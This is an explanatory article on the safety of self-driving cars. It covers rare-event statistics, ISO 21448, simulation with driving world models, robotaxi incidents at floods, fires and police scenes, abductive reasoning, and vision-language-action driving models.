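By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n miles, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. If a fleet has driven 270 million miles and no aircraft has come down in front of any of its cars, the rate of such events is probably below one per 90 million miles. Consistent with this record, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week could still meet such an event about every 18 weeks. If one had occurred in the 270 million miles, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, or one per 57 million miles.

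The rule assumes that future miles resemble past ones, which is doubtful when a company expands to new cities. It also bounds only the rate of the event the company counted, so miles without a crashing aircraft don't show how a car would respond to one. To bound the crash rate, the company would have to count crash-free miles driven with the same version of its software, which it updates often. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out that repeating a full road-testing campaign before every update would probably be unaffordable.

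### Ten times more miles

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagined two worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 types of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 types, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. A company that has driven only a few million miles can't tell which world it is in by counting surprises per mile, because the rate is the same in both.

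If each type occurs once in L miles on average, the share of types still unseen after m miles is e^(−m/L). The table generously assumes that the company permanently fixes how the system handles each type the first time it appears.

| Miles driven | 100 types: share unseen | 100 types: miles between surprises | 100,000 types: share unseen | 100,000 types: miles between surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
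| 100 million | 37% | 2.7 million | 99.9% | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | 0.005% | 22 billion | 99% | 1.01 million |
| 10 billion | Practically none | Practically no surprises | 90% | 1.1 million |

If surprises have a light-tailed distribution, increasing driving from 100 million to a billion miles nearly eliminates the problem, but with a heavy-tailed distribution the same increase lengthens the interval between surprises by less than 1%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a company might never reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. Cars would also need to recognize when a situation is new and cope with it.

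In reality, some event types are rarer than others, so the truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose the second most common type is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and the kth 1/k² as frequent. Driving ten times as many miles then cuts the chance that the next surprise is of a new type by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10). If that chance starts at 30%, it falls to 9.5% after one tenfold increase and to 3% after another. If frequency falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.25, the same two increases reduce the chance only from 30% to 19% and then 12%. In both cases progress continues, as the optimists expect, but each further gain requires ten times as much driving as the last.

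A growing company can meet more new surprises each week even as each mile becomes safer. If its weekly miles and its accumulated miles both grow tenfold, it meets ten times as many surprises a week. With the 1/k² tail, each surprise is only 3.2 times less likely to be new, so the company meets about three times as many new ones a week as before. One would therefore expect a run of recalls during an expansion, like Waymo's in 2026, even if the data-driven approach were working.

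Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how heavy the tail of real emergencies is, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Ordinary traffic has a long tail, at least in simulation. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) reports that 15 of 175 observed scenario classes contained 85,120 of 113,767 segments of simulated driving, while the other 160 shared the remaining quarter. But a simulator contains only what its programmers put in, so this result is weak evidence about events such as a crashing aircraft.

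Researchers have also tried to calculate how much data would make a collection complete. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes one method, which treats the question like drawing coloured balls from an urn until every colour has come up. Being 95% sure of having met all 100 types at least once takes about 760 million miles in Koopman's light-tailed world and about 1.45 trillion in his heavy-tailed world. The calculation needs a probability for every type, including any that nobody has met, so someone first has to assume how rare the unknown types are.

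### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

Carmakers have a formal procedure for this problem in the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in how well the system performs. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. The San Antonio flood is a clear case for ISO 21448 because a car can drive into floodwater without any part having broken. The standard applies to automation from Level 1 to Level 5, and to remote staff when their help could create a hazard.

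Engineers classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous, which gives four areas. A draft of the standard, ISO (2021), calls the unknown hazardous scenarios "Area 3". The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas by finding unknown hazards and changing the design so that the system handles known hazardous scenarios safely.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets out the order of work. The engineers first describe the system and its operational design domain. They identify hazards and decide how much remaining risk they will accept, then look for weaknesses in the system and for conditions that would expose them, such as floodwater on a fast road. They test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any stage, they modify the system and repeat the process. If the risk is low enough, they can release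 the system. The final standard also covers what the company should observe after release and how it should resolve problems.

The company has to show that its cars are unlikely enough to encounter more unknown scenarios, but it doesn't have to list them. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the industry standards association ASAM, describes the required likelihood as "sufficiently low". One way to support such a claim is the rule of three, with n as the number of miles driven since the last new hazard appeared.

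Koopman and Wagner doubt that a company could afford to gather enough evidence if unexpected events have a heavy tail, with many types that are each rare. They imagine a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and 10 million miles of road tests. A type of event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are 50 types this rare, about 18 would be missing, and the deployed cars would meet one of these every 5.4 million miles on average. The simulation wouldn't include the missing types if it only replayed and varied the recordings.

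They propose accepting some uncertainty at launch and reducing it quickly afterwards by investigating near misses before they turn into crashes. That is more realistic than demanding proof in advance, but it means that some unknown hazards will be discovered on public roads, where the first car to meet one has little protection beyond general caution. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) argues that because developers can never rule out unknown unknowns on open roads, their safety case should state how they have dealt with them.

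A flooded road and an aircraft on a freeway are no longer unknown in this sense, since both have been in the news. By the standard's logic, a company should include both in its hazard analysis, although it may decide that the aircraft is rare enough to accept the risk. The remaining unknowns are details, such as a loose wheel in the next lane or a current that pushes a car sideways before it floats.

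### Generating scenes no car has recorded

Simulation used to depend heavily on recorded roads and hand-built models of objects. A driving world model works differently. It is a network trained to predict what the sensors would register next, given what they registered before and what the car does:

next sensor data = model(past sensor data, car's action, description of the scene)

An engineer describes a scene, and the model generates its first moments. The driving software receives the generated images and lidar points as if they came from real sensors, then chooses how to steer and brake. The model generates each next moment based on the software's latest choice, so if the car brakes, it approaches a tornado or truck ahead more slowly. Engineers can use this to test the software a thousand times in an afternoon on an event that occurs once in 100 billion miles.

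Waymo announced its version in February 2026. It started from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and was trained on an extremely large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene through written instructions, the layout of the road and traffic, or the car's own movements. Waymo says its model stays realistic when the simulated car strays far from the original route, while older methods that reconstruct a recorded street tend to break down visually.

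Building a simulation model on general video is the best answer so far to Koopman and Wagner's example. The developer they imagined could simulate only variations on 100 million recorded miles. Waymo's model draws on video of things its cars have never encountered, so its coverage of rare events no longer depends only on how far the fleet has driven.

The disasters and extreme conditions in Waymo's announcement are a tornado, a raging fire, a flooded cul-de-sac, and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and in a tropical city; no example in the announcement involves an aircraft. The other examples are several traffic hazards, including a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and encounters with an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

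The flood scene shows furniture floating in still water on a suburban dead-end street. The San Antonio accident happened two months later. Waymo has not said whether it used generated floods to train the software in that car, so the accident can't be used to judge the method. But it shows that a company can generate a convincing flood scene while its cars still respond badly to a real flood. The announcement has no figures on whether generated scenes improved driving or how closely they match real sensor data.

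Adding an aircraft to a simulation would be easy. Waymo's model can convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with camera and lidar data, so engineers could in principle start from the video of the Oklahoma near miss and vary the aircraft's speed, height and direction. But simulation, as Koopman complained in 2018, "only tests things you have thought of". A generator that takes written instructions eases this restriction, because engineers can try a strange idea by writing a sentence instead of spending weeks on modelling. They could also ask a language model for thousands of ideas, but these would still tend to be events that people have already described somewhere.

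Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn of a related problem, known in software testing as the pesticide paradox. Engineers who correct a system until it passes the same set of simulations have removed only the faults that those simulations can reveal. The remaining faults may involve situations only slightly different from the ones tested. Engineers can guard against this by generating new scenes for every round of tests, which a world model makes easy.

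Simulating the physics accurately is a harder problem. A model can produce a flood that looks right to a person but has the wrong lidar data. Real floodwater reflects very few lidar pulses back to the sensor, and Genie 3 learned from video, which contains no lidar data. The model therefore has to learn this from Waymo's further training. If that training included few floods, the model may generate solid returns from the water surface, and software trained on those scenes would learn to detect water by a signal that is missing on a real road.

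Getting the simulated consequences right matters even more. If a generated car drives through 60 cm of water and comes out the other side, reinforcement learning will reward the crossing. Video seldom shows the water's depth or the car's weight, so a network can't easily learn from video when a car will float. Similarly, an aircraft that touches down at 33 metres per second and slows at 4 metres per second squared slides for about 136 metres. If the simulator makes it slow twice as fast, it stops in 68 metres, and the car learns to expect clear road where a real aircraft would still be sliding.

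Engineers could calculate the outcome with conventional physics and use the world model only to generate the images and lidar. They could also train a water detector on generated floods and test it on real ones, such as those in the Brisbane recordings by Malone and colleagues. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations of ordinary things, but he bets that it won't be enough, because a generator trained on statistics has statistical limits too. His bet is reasonable, but he made it without test results, and Waymo has published none that would settle the question.

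### Failing again after a fix

Rare situations do not seem to explain all of Waymo's failures in 2026. Some failures were new, including the collision after something obstructed the police officer. But the company's cars also kept entering closed freeway lanes after a software remedy for construction zones. More miles of driving would not obviously have prevented that, since lane closures are not rare.

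The flood cases are weaker evidence here than they first appear. In Atlanta, Waymo's restrictions on where and when its cars drove failed. This does not show that training on floods fails to generalise, because Waymo had not claimed to have deployed any such training.

School buses make a better test because they look similar and their flashing lights always mean the same thing. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 times a Waymo illegally passed a stopped bus. At least five happened after the company told the district about a software fix. Koopman cites a later Wired report about a school district that tried to help train the cars to stop for buses, without success.

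He suspects that end-to-end learning is partly to blame. When a network has learned a wrong behavior, engineers may struggle to work out which new examples would correct it. He calls this speculation, and a planner that gives too much weight to a competing goal could produce the same violations. Either way, a shortage of examples does not easily explain the trouble with school buses.

News reports also give a biased sample of fixes, because faults that stay fixed don't make the news. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). None of the 2026 recalls described above concerns that fault. So the repeated failures show that Waymo's fixes sometimes generalise poorly, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

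A formula from Pal and colleagues separates the two ways to improve. Let B be the share of situations that the training data covers poorly. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered situations + B × accuracy in poorly covered ones

Suppose B, the share of situations that the data covers poorly, is 5%. If a system responds correctly 99.9% of the time in well-covered situations and 80% of the time in poorly covered ones, its overall accuracy is 98.9%. Perfecting its behaviour in well-covered situations would raise that only to 99.0%. Collecting or generating enough data to halve B would raise it to 99.4%. Raising accuracy in poorly covered situations from 80% to 95%, without any new coverage, would raise it to 99.7%.

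More driving data and simulation mainly reduce the share of situations that training covers poorly, while advocates of situational reasoning hope to make the software more accurate in those situations. Varied data can do this too, since it sometimes teaches a network a more general rule. A company could check for this by training a fix on road closures in Phoenix and testing it on closures in the Bay Area. If the software did much worse in the Bay Area, more recordings from Phoenix would be unlikely to help there.

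## Inferring what is happening from indirect signs

Self-driving software would do better in situations its training covers poorly if it could infer a hidden cause from its visible effects. Drivers often see the effects first, such as smoke from a fire that is still out of sight or traffic stopped for a crash around a bend. A system that responds only once it detects the hazard itself loses seconds it could have used to react.

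### Abduction on a freeway

Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction, or inference to the best explanation. It starts from an observation and looks for the cause that best explains it. Deduction works in the other direction, from a known cause to its consequences. For example, if an aircraft lands on a freeway, drivers will brake. But drivers brake for many reasons, so someone who sees only brake lights has to choose between explanations and may have to change their mind a moment later.

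Suppose a driver sees all the cars ahead brake hard on a sunny afternoon, and then a shadow crosses the lanes. The shadow comes from an aircraft overhead, which the car's roof hides from the driver. Some drivers further ahead may have seen the aircraft in their mirrors, but this driver has to infer what is happening from the brake lights and the shadow alone.

Bayes' rule shows how much each sign should count:

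new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the explanation is true / chance of the sign if it is false)

In an illustrative case, when every lane brakes hard, a landing aircraft is the cause one time in a million. A dark shadow with wings appears in half of those landings, since the sun has to be in the right place, and by coincidence in one of every 10,000 other cases. The shadow is therefore 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000 times as likely when an aircraft is landing, which raises the odds from 1 in a million to about 1 in 200. If the shadow also moves along the road instead of across it, as 90% of shadows from landing aircraft and 1% of the other shadows do, the odds increase 90-fold and the probability of a landing reaches about 31%.

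No single sign is close to conclusive, but together they justify braking. The driver can also lift off the accelerator before the probability gets that high. Doing so has almost no downside, so a 1 in 200 chance is reason enough.

The shadow also indicates the aircraft's height. The sun is about half a degree wide, which blurs the edge of every shadow by roughly

blur = 0.009 × distance from the object to its shadow

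When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, an aircraft at a height of 30 metres is 42 metres from its shadow, and the shadow's edges are blurred over about 40 centimetres. A light aircraft's wing, around 1.5 metres from front to back, still casts a dark band. At 300 metres, the blur is nearly 4 metres wide and the wing casts only a faint smudge. Drivers don't calculate this, but anyone who has watched their own plane's shadow sharpen before landing has seen the effect.

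Once the driver suspects a landing, other everyday knowledge fills in what will happen next.

| What the driver concludes | What the driver has to know |
|---|---|
| Everyone ahead is reacting to the same thing | People seldom brake hard in every lane at once without a reason |
| A small aircraft is very low and following the road | How shadows change with height, and that pilots need a long, straight surface |
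| It will touch down within about 270 metres, in some eight seconds | Without power it can only glide, perhaps nine metres forward for each metre of height |
| It may burn after it stops | Light aircraft usually carry petrol in their wings, and a collision can tear a tank open |
| People will climb out onto the road | Aircraft have people in them, and people get away from fire |
| A lane or shoulder has to stay open | Fire engines and ambulances come by road, often through the queue |

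The last three rows matter for where a car stops. A car that only brakes for solid objects could avoid the wreck and still stop beside leaking fuel or in the gap that an ambulance needs. The California DMV's *Driver's Handbook* warns that people who drive to the scene of a fire or collision can be arrested for getting in the way of rescuers. It also says drivers must obey an officer's or firefighter's orders even when these conflict with signs, signals or the law.

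Background knowledge can also weaken an inference. Beside an airport, aircraft shadows cross the freeway all day. If a shadow appears by coincidence in 1 of every 100 braking episodes instead of 1 in 10,000, it raises the odds only to 1 in 20,000, and a driver who knows about the runway is right to give it little weight.

### Smoke and no cones

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and where the fire crew had not put out any cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with a remote worker guiding it, and the crew put cones across two of the three through lanes. Nobody was hurt. Zoox describes the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), and TNW's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places it in Las Vegas.

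Smoke was the main thing visible. The filing doesn't mention flashing lights, flames or people, though some of them may also have been visible. A driver would have had to infer that a fire was close by and that firefighters, hoses and parked engines might be inside the smoke. The lack of cones didn't mean the road was safe, because a crew that has just arrived has more urgent things to do than put them out.

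Smoke is difficult for a car that relies on avoiding solid objects. Smoke and steam can look similar in lidar data, and engineers have good reason to filter out steam so that the car doesn't brake at every steaming manhole. Such a filter might also remove the smoke of a burning building. Whether this happened in Las Vegas is unknown, because Zoox left the cause field of the form blank. The hard braking suggests that the software detected something once the car was inside, but Zoox hasn't identified it.

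Zoox's descriptions of the remedy leave it unclear what the old software could do. According to the filing, the update improves an existing ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke. But in a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by Quartz (2026), the company said it was adding heavy smoke to its existing detection of emergency scenes. If the statement is accurate, the old software already had some way of recognising emergency scenes but didn't use smoke as a sign of one, at least in a case like this.

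While the engineers worked on the update, Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, according to the first version of its filing with NHTSA. The new software reached all 105 recalled vehicles on 15 July. Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event like it, so there is only one case for judging the fault or the fix.

### Police cars as obstacles

The Waymo that met a traffic break on 6 November 2026 had more evidence available. Officers were clearing debris from northbound Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area, and a passenger in the front row of waiting traffic filmed what happened. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer then swerved into the gap, and the Waymo stayed back with everyone else. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries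 to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the California Highway Patrol confirmed to NBC Bay Area that several officers had used their cars to stop it.

Some accounts make the car sound more reckless than the evidence supports. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* has the car speeding past in its headline, but the article describes patrol cars blocking the attempt. It also gives a different reason for the traffic break, a construction vehicle and workers on the road ahead. Richman, in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*, notes that one widely shared copy of the clip is labeled as sped up, so that copy can't be used to judge the car's speed.

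A driver could see the patrol cars, the held traffic and the open road beyond, but not the debris or the officers' purpose. The driver had to infer that the police were going slowly to hold everyone back, and that this was why the road ahead was empty. Utah Highway Patrol's *Traffic Slow Downs* describes the usual form of the manoeuvre, in which a trooper switches on the emergency lights and weaves across all the lanes, normally for a minute or two, and nobody may pass.

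Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the software had identified the cars as police cars. Waymo has told passengers that its system is designed to recognise police sirens and lights and to pull over as appropriate. Pulling over is the right response to a police car coming up from behind, but it doesn't help with one weaving slowly in front. The hesitation might mean that the planner was taking the police into account, or only that it was waiting for the gap to widen. Waymo had not answered NBC Bay Area's questions when the station ran its report, and the Highway Patrol said it had not been in touch with the company. It was unclear whether anyone was inside the Waymo car.

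Nearly a year earlier, a Waymo carrying a passenger had driven through an armed arrest in Los Angeles. It happened at about 3:40 a.m. on 28 November 2025, though some later reports put it in December, when the video spread. Police had stopped a stolen white truck after a chase. Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff* describes several cruisers with lights and sirens on, and a suspect held at gunpoint. The Waymo turned left at the junction and drove past the truck. ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025) names the junction as First Street and Broadway, and quotes Waymo as saying that the car was near the scene for "no more than 15 seconds".

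A driver who recognised the situation would have inferred that shots might follow, that the danger extended well beyond the cruisers, and that an open lane next to an arrest was unsafe. Waymo says its car came to a street that police vehicles were blocking and turned into an open one, where other vehicles were also driving. *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) adds that, according to the police, officers closed the area to traffic only afterwards. The two accounts are consistent if the cruisers happened to block one street before anyone had set up a cordon.

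Waymo hasn't said how its software interpreted the lights, the sirens or the guns. In both of its cases, the car may have treated police vehicles as an obstruction and looked for a way round, as it should with a double-parked lorry. But a cruiser parked across a lane is meant to close much more of the road than the five metres or so it takes up. The Los Angeles case is weaker evidence for this explanation, because human drivers were using the same street and may have made the same mistake.

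Other drivers' behaviour can be a confusing sign of what is happening. When a grass fire closed Interstate 280 on 30 August 2025, a Waymo car tried to drive along the shoulder, apparently to get past the traffic, and then had to reverse to make way for cars using the shoulder to get back to the nearest exit. The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) reports that a patrol officer called the company, got permission to take the wheel and drove the car off the freeway the wrong way. Wrong-way driving is normally about the most dangerous thing a car can do on a freeway, but here it was the way out because the road was closed and an officer was in charge.

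### Writing the reasoning down as rules

Some researchers have tried to program this kind of reasoning explicitly. Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021), in *AUTO-DISCERN*, argue that a car should use machine learning for seeing and logic for deciding. Neural networks label the objects in each camera image, along with their positions, speeds and lanes. The labels become a list of facts, and a program combines the facts with driving rules and the immediate aim, such as "turn left", to select an action:

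facts about the scene + driving rules + current aim → brake, cruise, change lane, and so on

They wrote the rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming well suited to rules with exceptions. Someone who sees a moving car normally concludes that it has a driver, but drops that conclusion on learning that it is a robotaxi. Each driving rule likewise has a default and a list of exceptions. The program can also print the chain of rules behind every decision, which would be useful to an engineer investigating what happened in San Antonio or Burlingame.

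Kothawade and colleagues catalogued 35 rules and thought that the total number people use is not very large, but a single rule can need many exceptions. In one of their examples, a car behind a slow vehicle should change lanes to go faster unless the other lanes are blocked. At a traffic break with a gap beside the patrol cars, a car following this rule would change lanes, as the Waymo tried to do. An engineer could add an exception for weaving police cars in a few minutes, and the program would then apply it every time the labels were right, but somebody has to think of each exception first.

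They also claim that the decisions will always be correct if the rules and the input are correct, but the input may be wrong or incomplete. In Las Vegas, a rule about fire scenes would have needed the label "fire scene" or at least "heavy smoke", and Zoox recalled its software because it might not detect the smoke. The design also assumes a labelled image only every second or so, which is slow for freeway driving.

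AUTO-DISCERN's driving rules mostly run forwards, from facts to an action. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019) describes a system built around abduction, in which a logic program takes the output of vision networks and searches for explanations of what changes from frame to frame. Suppose a cyclist vanishes from the image as a lorry goes by. The cyclist may have left the camera's view, the detector may have missed them, or they may be behind the lorry. If the lorry overlapped the place where the cyclist was last seen, the program can select the last explanation, keep the hidden cyclist in its description of the scene, and predict that they will reappear.

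The method was evaluated on KITTIMOD and MOT, two established benchmarks. The later version, *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), revises its explanations in real time and can answer questions about them. Tracking a hidden cyclist is useful and is a real case of abductive reasoning, but it falls far short of recognising an armed arrest.

Abduction involves two tasks, thinking of possible explanations and choosing among them. Logic programs and Bayes' rule work well for choosing, but someone has to supply the list of explanations. In the freeway example, the hard part was getting "an aircraft is landing" onto the list. Without it, even a perfectly clear shadow would only make an ordinary traffic jam look slightly odd.

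### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar combination

Language models could help to fill in that list, because people have written about nearly everything that happens on roads. They were used early on to catch semantic anomalies, which are scenes where each object is familiar but the combination is not, such as a stop sign printed in an advertisement or a traffic light on the back of a lorry. The anomaly scores used for chairs and surfboards tend to miss these scenes because each object looks normal.

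Real failures of this sort in Teslas prompted *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi et al., 2023). In the system it describes, an object detector puts the scene into words, and a language model judges whether anything there could lead the vehicle into a mistake. Elhafsi and colleagues tested the system on driving and compared it with two existing detectors of out-of-distribution input (input unlike the training data) that worked on different principles. Each method was better at some types of anomaly than at others, so a language model is more useful alongside a conventional detector than in place of one.

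In a second experiment, a language model monitored a robot that handled objects under the control of an end-to-end network. The language model generally flagged the things that a person would expect to cause trouble, but the network often failed in erratic ways that no person would have predicted, and the monitor was less useful for those failures. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but even a perfect one would have this problem, because knowing that a scene is strange to people doesn't reveal whether a particular driving network will fail on it.

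Asking a large model about every frame is also slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) therefore puts a fast check in front. The check turns each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that scenes with similar meanings get similar numbers, and compares it with stored embeddings of normal drives. In its simplest form:

anomaly score = 1 − similarity to the closest normal scene

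The slower model has to reason only about scenes with a high score. For driving, the researchers reused the 2023 collection of simulated scenes, which has two kinds of anomaly, one involving stop signs and the other traffic lights, such as a truck carrying a light that is switched off. They first made embeddings from the object detector's raw descriptions, but these did not outperform GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can interpret images, when it reasoned through the scene step by step. One likely reason is that a list of objects leaves out how they are related, so "truck, traffic light" could describe either a truck waiting at a junction or a truck carrying a traffic light.

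The Los Angeles arrest, with its cruisers, truck, pedestrians and open lane, is close to a semantic anomaly in this sense. It is unclear whether a monitor that caught both of the simulated anomalies would also have caught the arrest, because the simulations tested only two kinds of misplaced sign.

### A learned category or a feed from responders

After California's freeway order, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, gave the common diagnosis that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and make sophisticated judgements, but many times "it can't understand context" (WPXI, 2026). The incidents above fit that description well. They would also fit a simpler explanation, that the software lacked a few categories its engineers could add.

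NHTSA's position gives the simpler diagnosis some support. On 8 July 2026, the day Zoox filed its recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, and denied that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. If such scenes are common, companies can record and label them, and a network can learn from the examples how much weight to give each sign. The multiplication in the freeway example doesn't require anything a person would call understanding.

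The traffic break is the weakest evidence that self-driving cars need to reason. Utah's patrol begins its explanation by assuring the public that the swerving trooper isn't drunk, so it evidently doesn't expect people to work out the manoeuvre. A reader of Petaluma360's *CrimeBeat* who had been through a traffic break on Highway 101 wrote in to ask why the motorcycle officer had been swerving. An officer replied that drivers often speed ahead of these breaks. Human reasoning therefore doesn't always produce the right response. A car that recognised the manoeuvre and had a rule against passing would do better than those drivers.

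A single "emergency scene" category would still not be enough for the car to choose a response, because the right response differs so much between scenes. At a traffic break, the car should stay behind the patrol cars. At a fire, it should stop short of the smoke, and at the grass fire, the way out was behind it. Engineers could divide the category and attach a response to each part, but that would bring back the problem of the 35 rules.

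False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a car passes 1,000 harmless clouds of steam or exhaust for every fire, and its smoke detector flags 95% of fires and 2% of harmless clouds. It will raise about 20 false alarms for each real one. If the car also requires flashing lights, and these are visible at 80% of fires and beside 2% of harmless clouds, about two in three alarms will be real. But the car will then miss fires that no fire engine has reached yet, where nobody else will stop it.

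A direct data feed would remove the need to interpret indirect signs. After Waymo's spring incidents, Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, said that transport agencies were already working to send construction data to exchanges that connect to vehicles, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. Emergency services could do something similar, and the Los Angeles police already have a 24-hour hotline for dealing with Waymo. But the data would arrive too late if responders were too busy to send it. In both Las Vegas and Los Angeles, they marked or closed the scene only after the robotaxi had driven through it.

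The feed would have to be automatic, such as a signal that a patrol car or fire engine broadcasts whenever its lights are on. With such a signal, the traffic break would probably have been easy to handle, and the arrest might have been too. Whether it would have helped at the fire depends on whether an engine was already there when the Zoox arrived. So the three field cases don't prove that a car needs general reasoning, since narrower remedies could plausibly have dealt with each.

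The aircraft, however, touches down about eight seconds after its shadow crosses the lanes, before any responder knows about it, and too few such landings have been recorded to train a system to recognize them. To use those eight seconds, a car has to infer that an aircraft is landing from knowledge that recorded driving doesn't provide. The most plausible source of that knowledge at present is a model trained on text and general video as well as driving footage.

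## Driving models that reason in language

A vision-language-action model begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on an enormous collection of images and text to answer questions about pictures. Engineers then train it on driving data to output a path for the car. Its general training included plenty about aeroplanes, floods and fires, and its makers hope this knowledge will guide the car in emergencies missing from the driving data. This can work only if recognising an emergency changes where the car goes. Tests in 2026 suggest that what these models write about a scene often has little effect on how they drive.

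### From camera images to a path

The chip company NVIDIA describes a model of this kind in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In NVIDIA's experiments, the model received two seconds of images from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with a record of the car's own movement. The software converts each picture into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. A picture of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The model then works through a fixed sequence:

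camera images → recent movement → written reasoning → path

Each item can depend on everything before it, so the path can in principle depend on the reasoning.

Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video, reads the images and writes a short text. In one example, it writes that the car is stopping at a junction because of a stop sign and has to let a black SUV and a white pickup truck go first.

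A smaller network, the action expert, then plans the path. For each tenth of a second over roughly the next six seconds, it outputs an acceleration and a curvature, which is how tightly the car turns. Simple equations convert these into movement:

new speed = old speed + 0.1 × acceleration

new heading ≈ old heading + 0.1 × speed × curvature

The action expert uses flow matching, which is related to the diffusion methods used in many image generators. Suppose a human driver in the training data braked at 5 metres per second squared, an acceleration of −5. Engineers mix this number with a random one, say 1, and an equal mixture gives −2. The network receives the mixture and learns to output the direction from the random number to the true one, which is −5 − 1 = −6. On the road, it starts from random numbers and takes ten small steps in the direction it has learned, so a start at 1 reaches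 −5 in ten steps of −0.6. Different starting numbers can lead to different sensible paths, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The method is also much faster than generating the path as 128 tokens, one at a time.

### Learning to give reasons

NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate driving from 80,000 hours of recordings made in 25 countries. To teach it to explain itself, the company then made 700,000 labelled video segments, which it calls the Chain of Causation dataset. Explanations in older datasets were often useless for this. Some were just advice to be cautious, which fits almost any behaviour, and others referred to events that had not happened yet, because the labeller had watched the whole video.

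In NVIDIA's dataset, each explanation gives a driving decision and its causes, all of which must be visible in the two seconds before the decision. Models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations. GPT-5 also graded a sample and rated their causal links far higher than those in free-form explanations. It may rate work by similar models too highly, but its grades agreed with human graders' 92% of the time.

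The causes are open-ended, so a labeller could write "aircraft", but the decisions come from a fixed list of 15, such as following the car ahead, changing lanes or pulling over. Stopping at a flood fits the list poorly, because the entry for stopping at fixed constraints covers stop lines, red lights, school buses and railway crossings. A closed list of decisions can restrict a model's response much as a closed list of categories restricts what a classifier can recognise. The two-second window is another limit, because an aircraft's shadow that crossed the road three seconds ago is no longer in the model's input.

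NVIDIA found that a model trained to imitate these explanations could still cite things that weren't in the scene or plan a path that didn't match its reasoning, so it added reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same scene, and each is rewarded for its reasoning, its path, and how well the two agree.

A large reasoning model acts as critic and scores the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. The agreement reward is 1 if the text and the path match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The path loses reward for collisions, jerky movement and distance from what the human driver did. Training then favours answers that beat the average for their group:

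advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If four answers score 4, 3, 3 and 2, the average is 3, so the model becomes more likely to produce the first answer and less likely to produce the last.

### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA's open-loop tests compare the model's planned path with the one a human driver took, and the model never controls the car. The model proposes six paths, and only the one closest to the human's is scored. In challenging scenarios, a version that output only paths was off by 0.994 metres on average. Naming the manoeuvre before planning reduced the error to 0.928 metres, and writing out the full reasoning reduced it to 0.868. So about half of the improvement came from stating what the car would do, without explaining why. The full improvement is under 13 centimetres, but the important choice in an emergency may be whether to stop or carry on.

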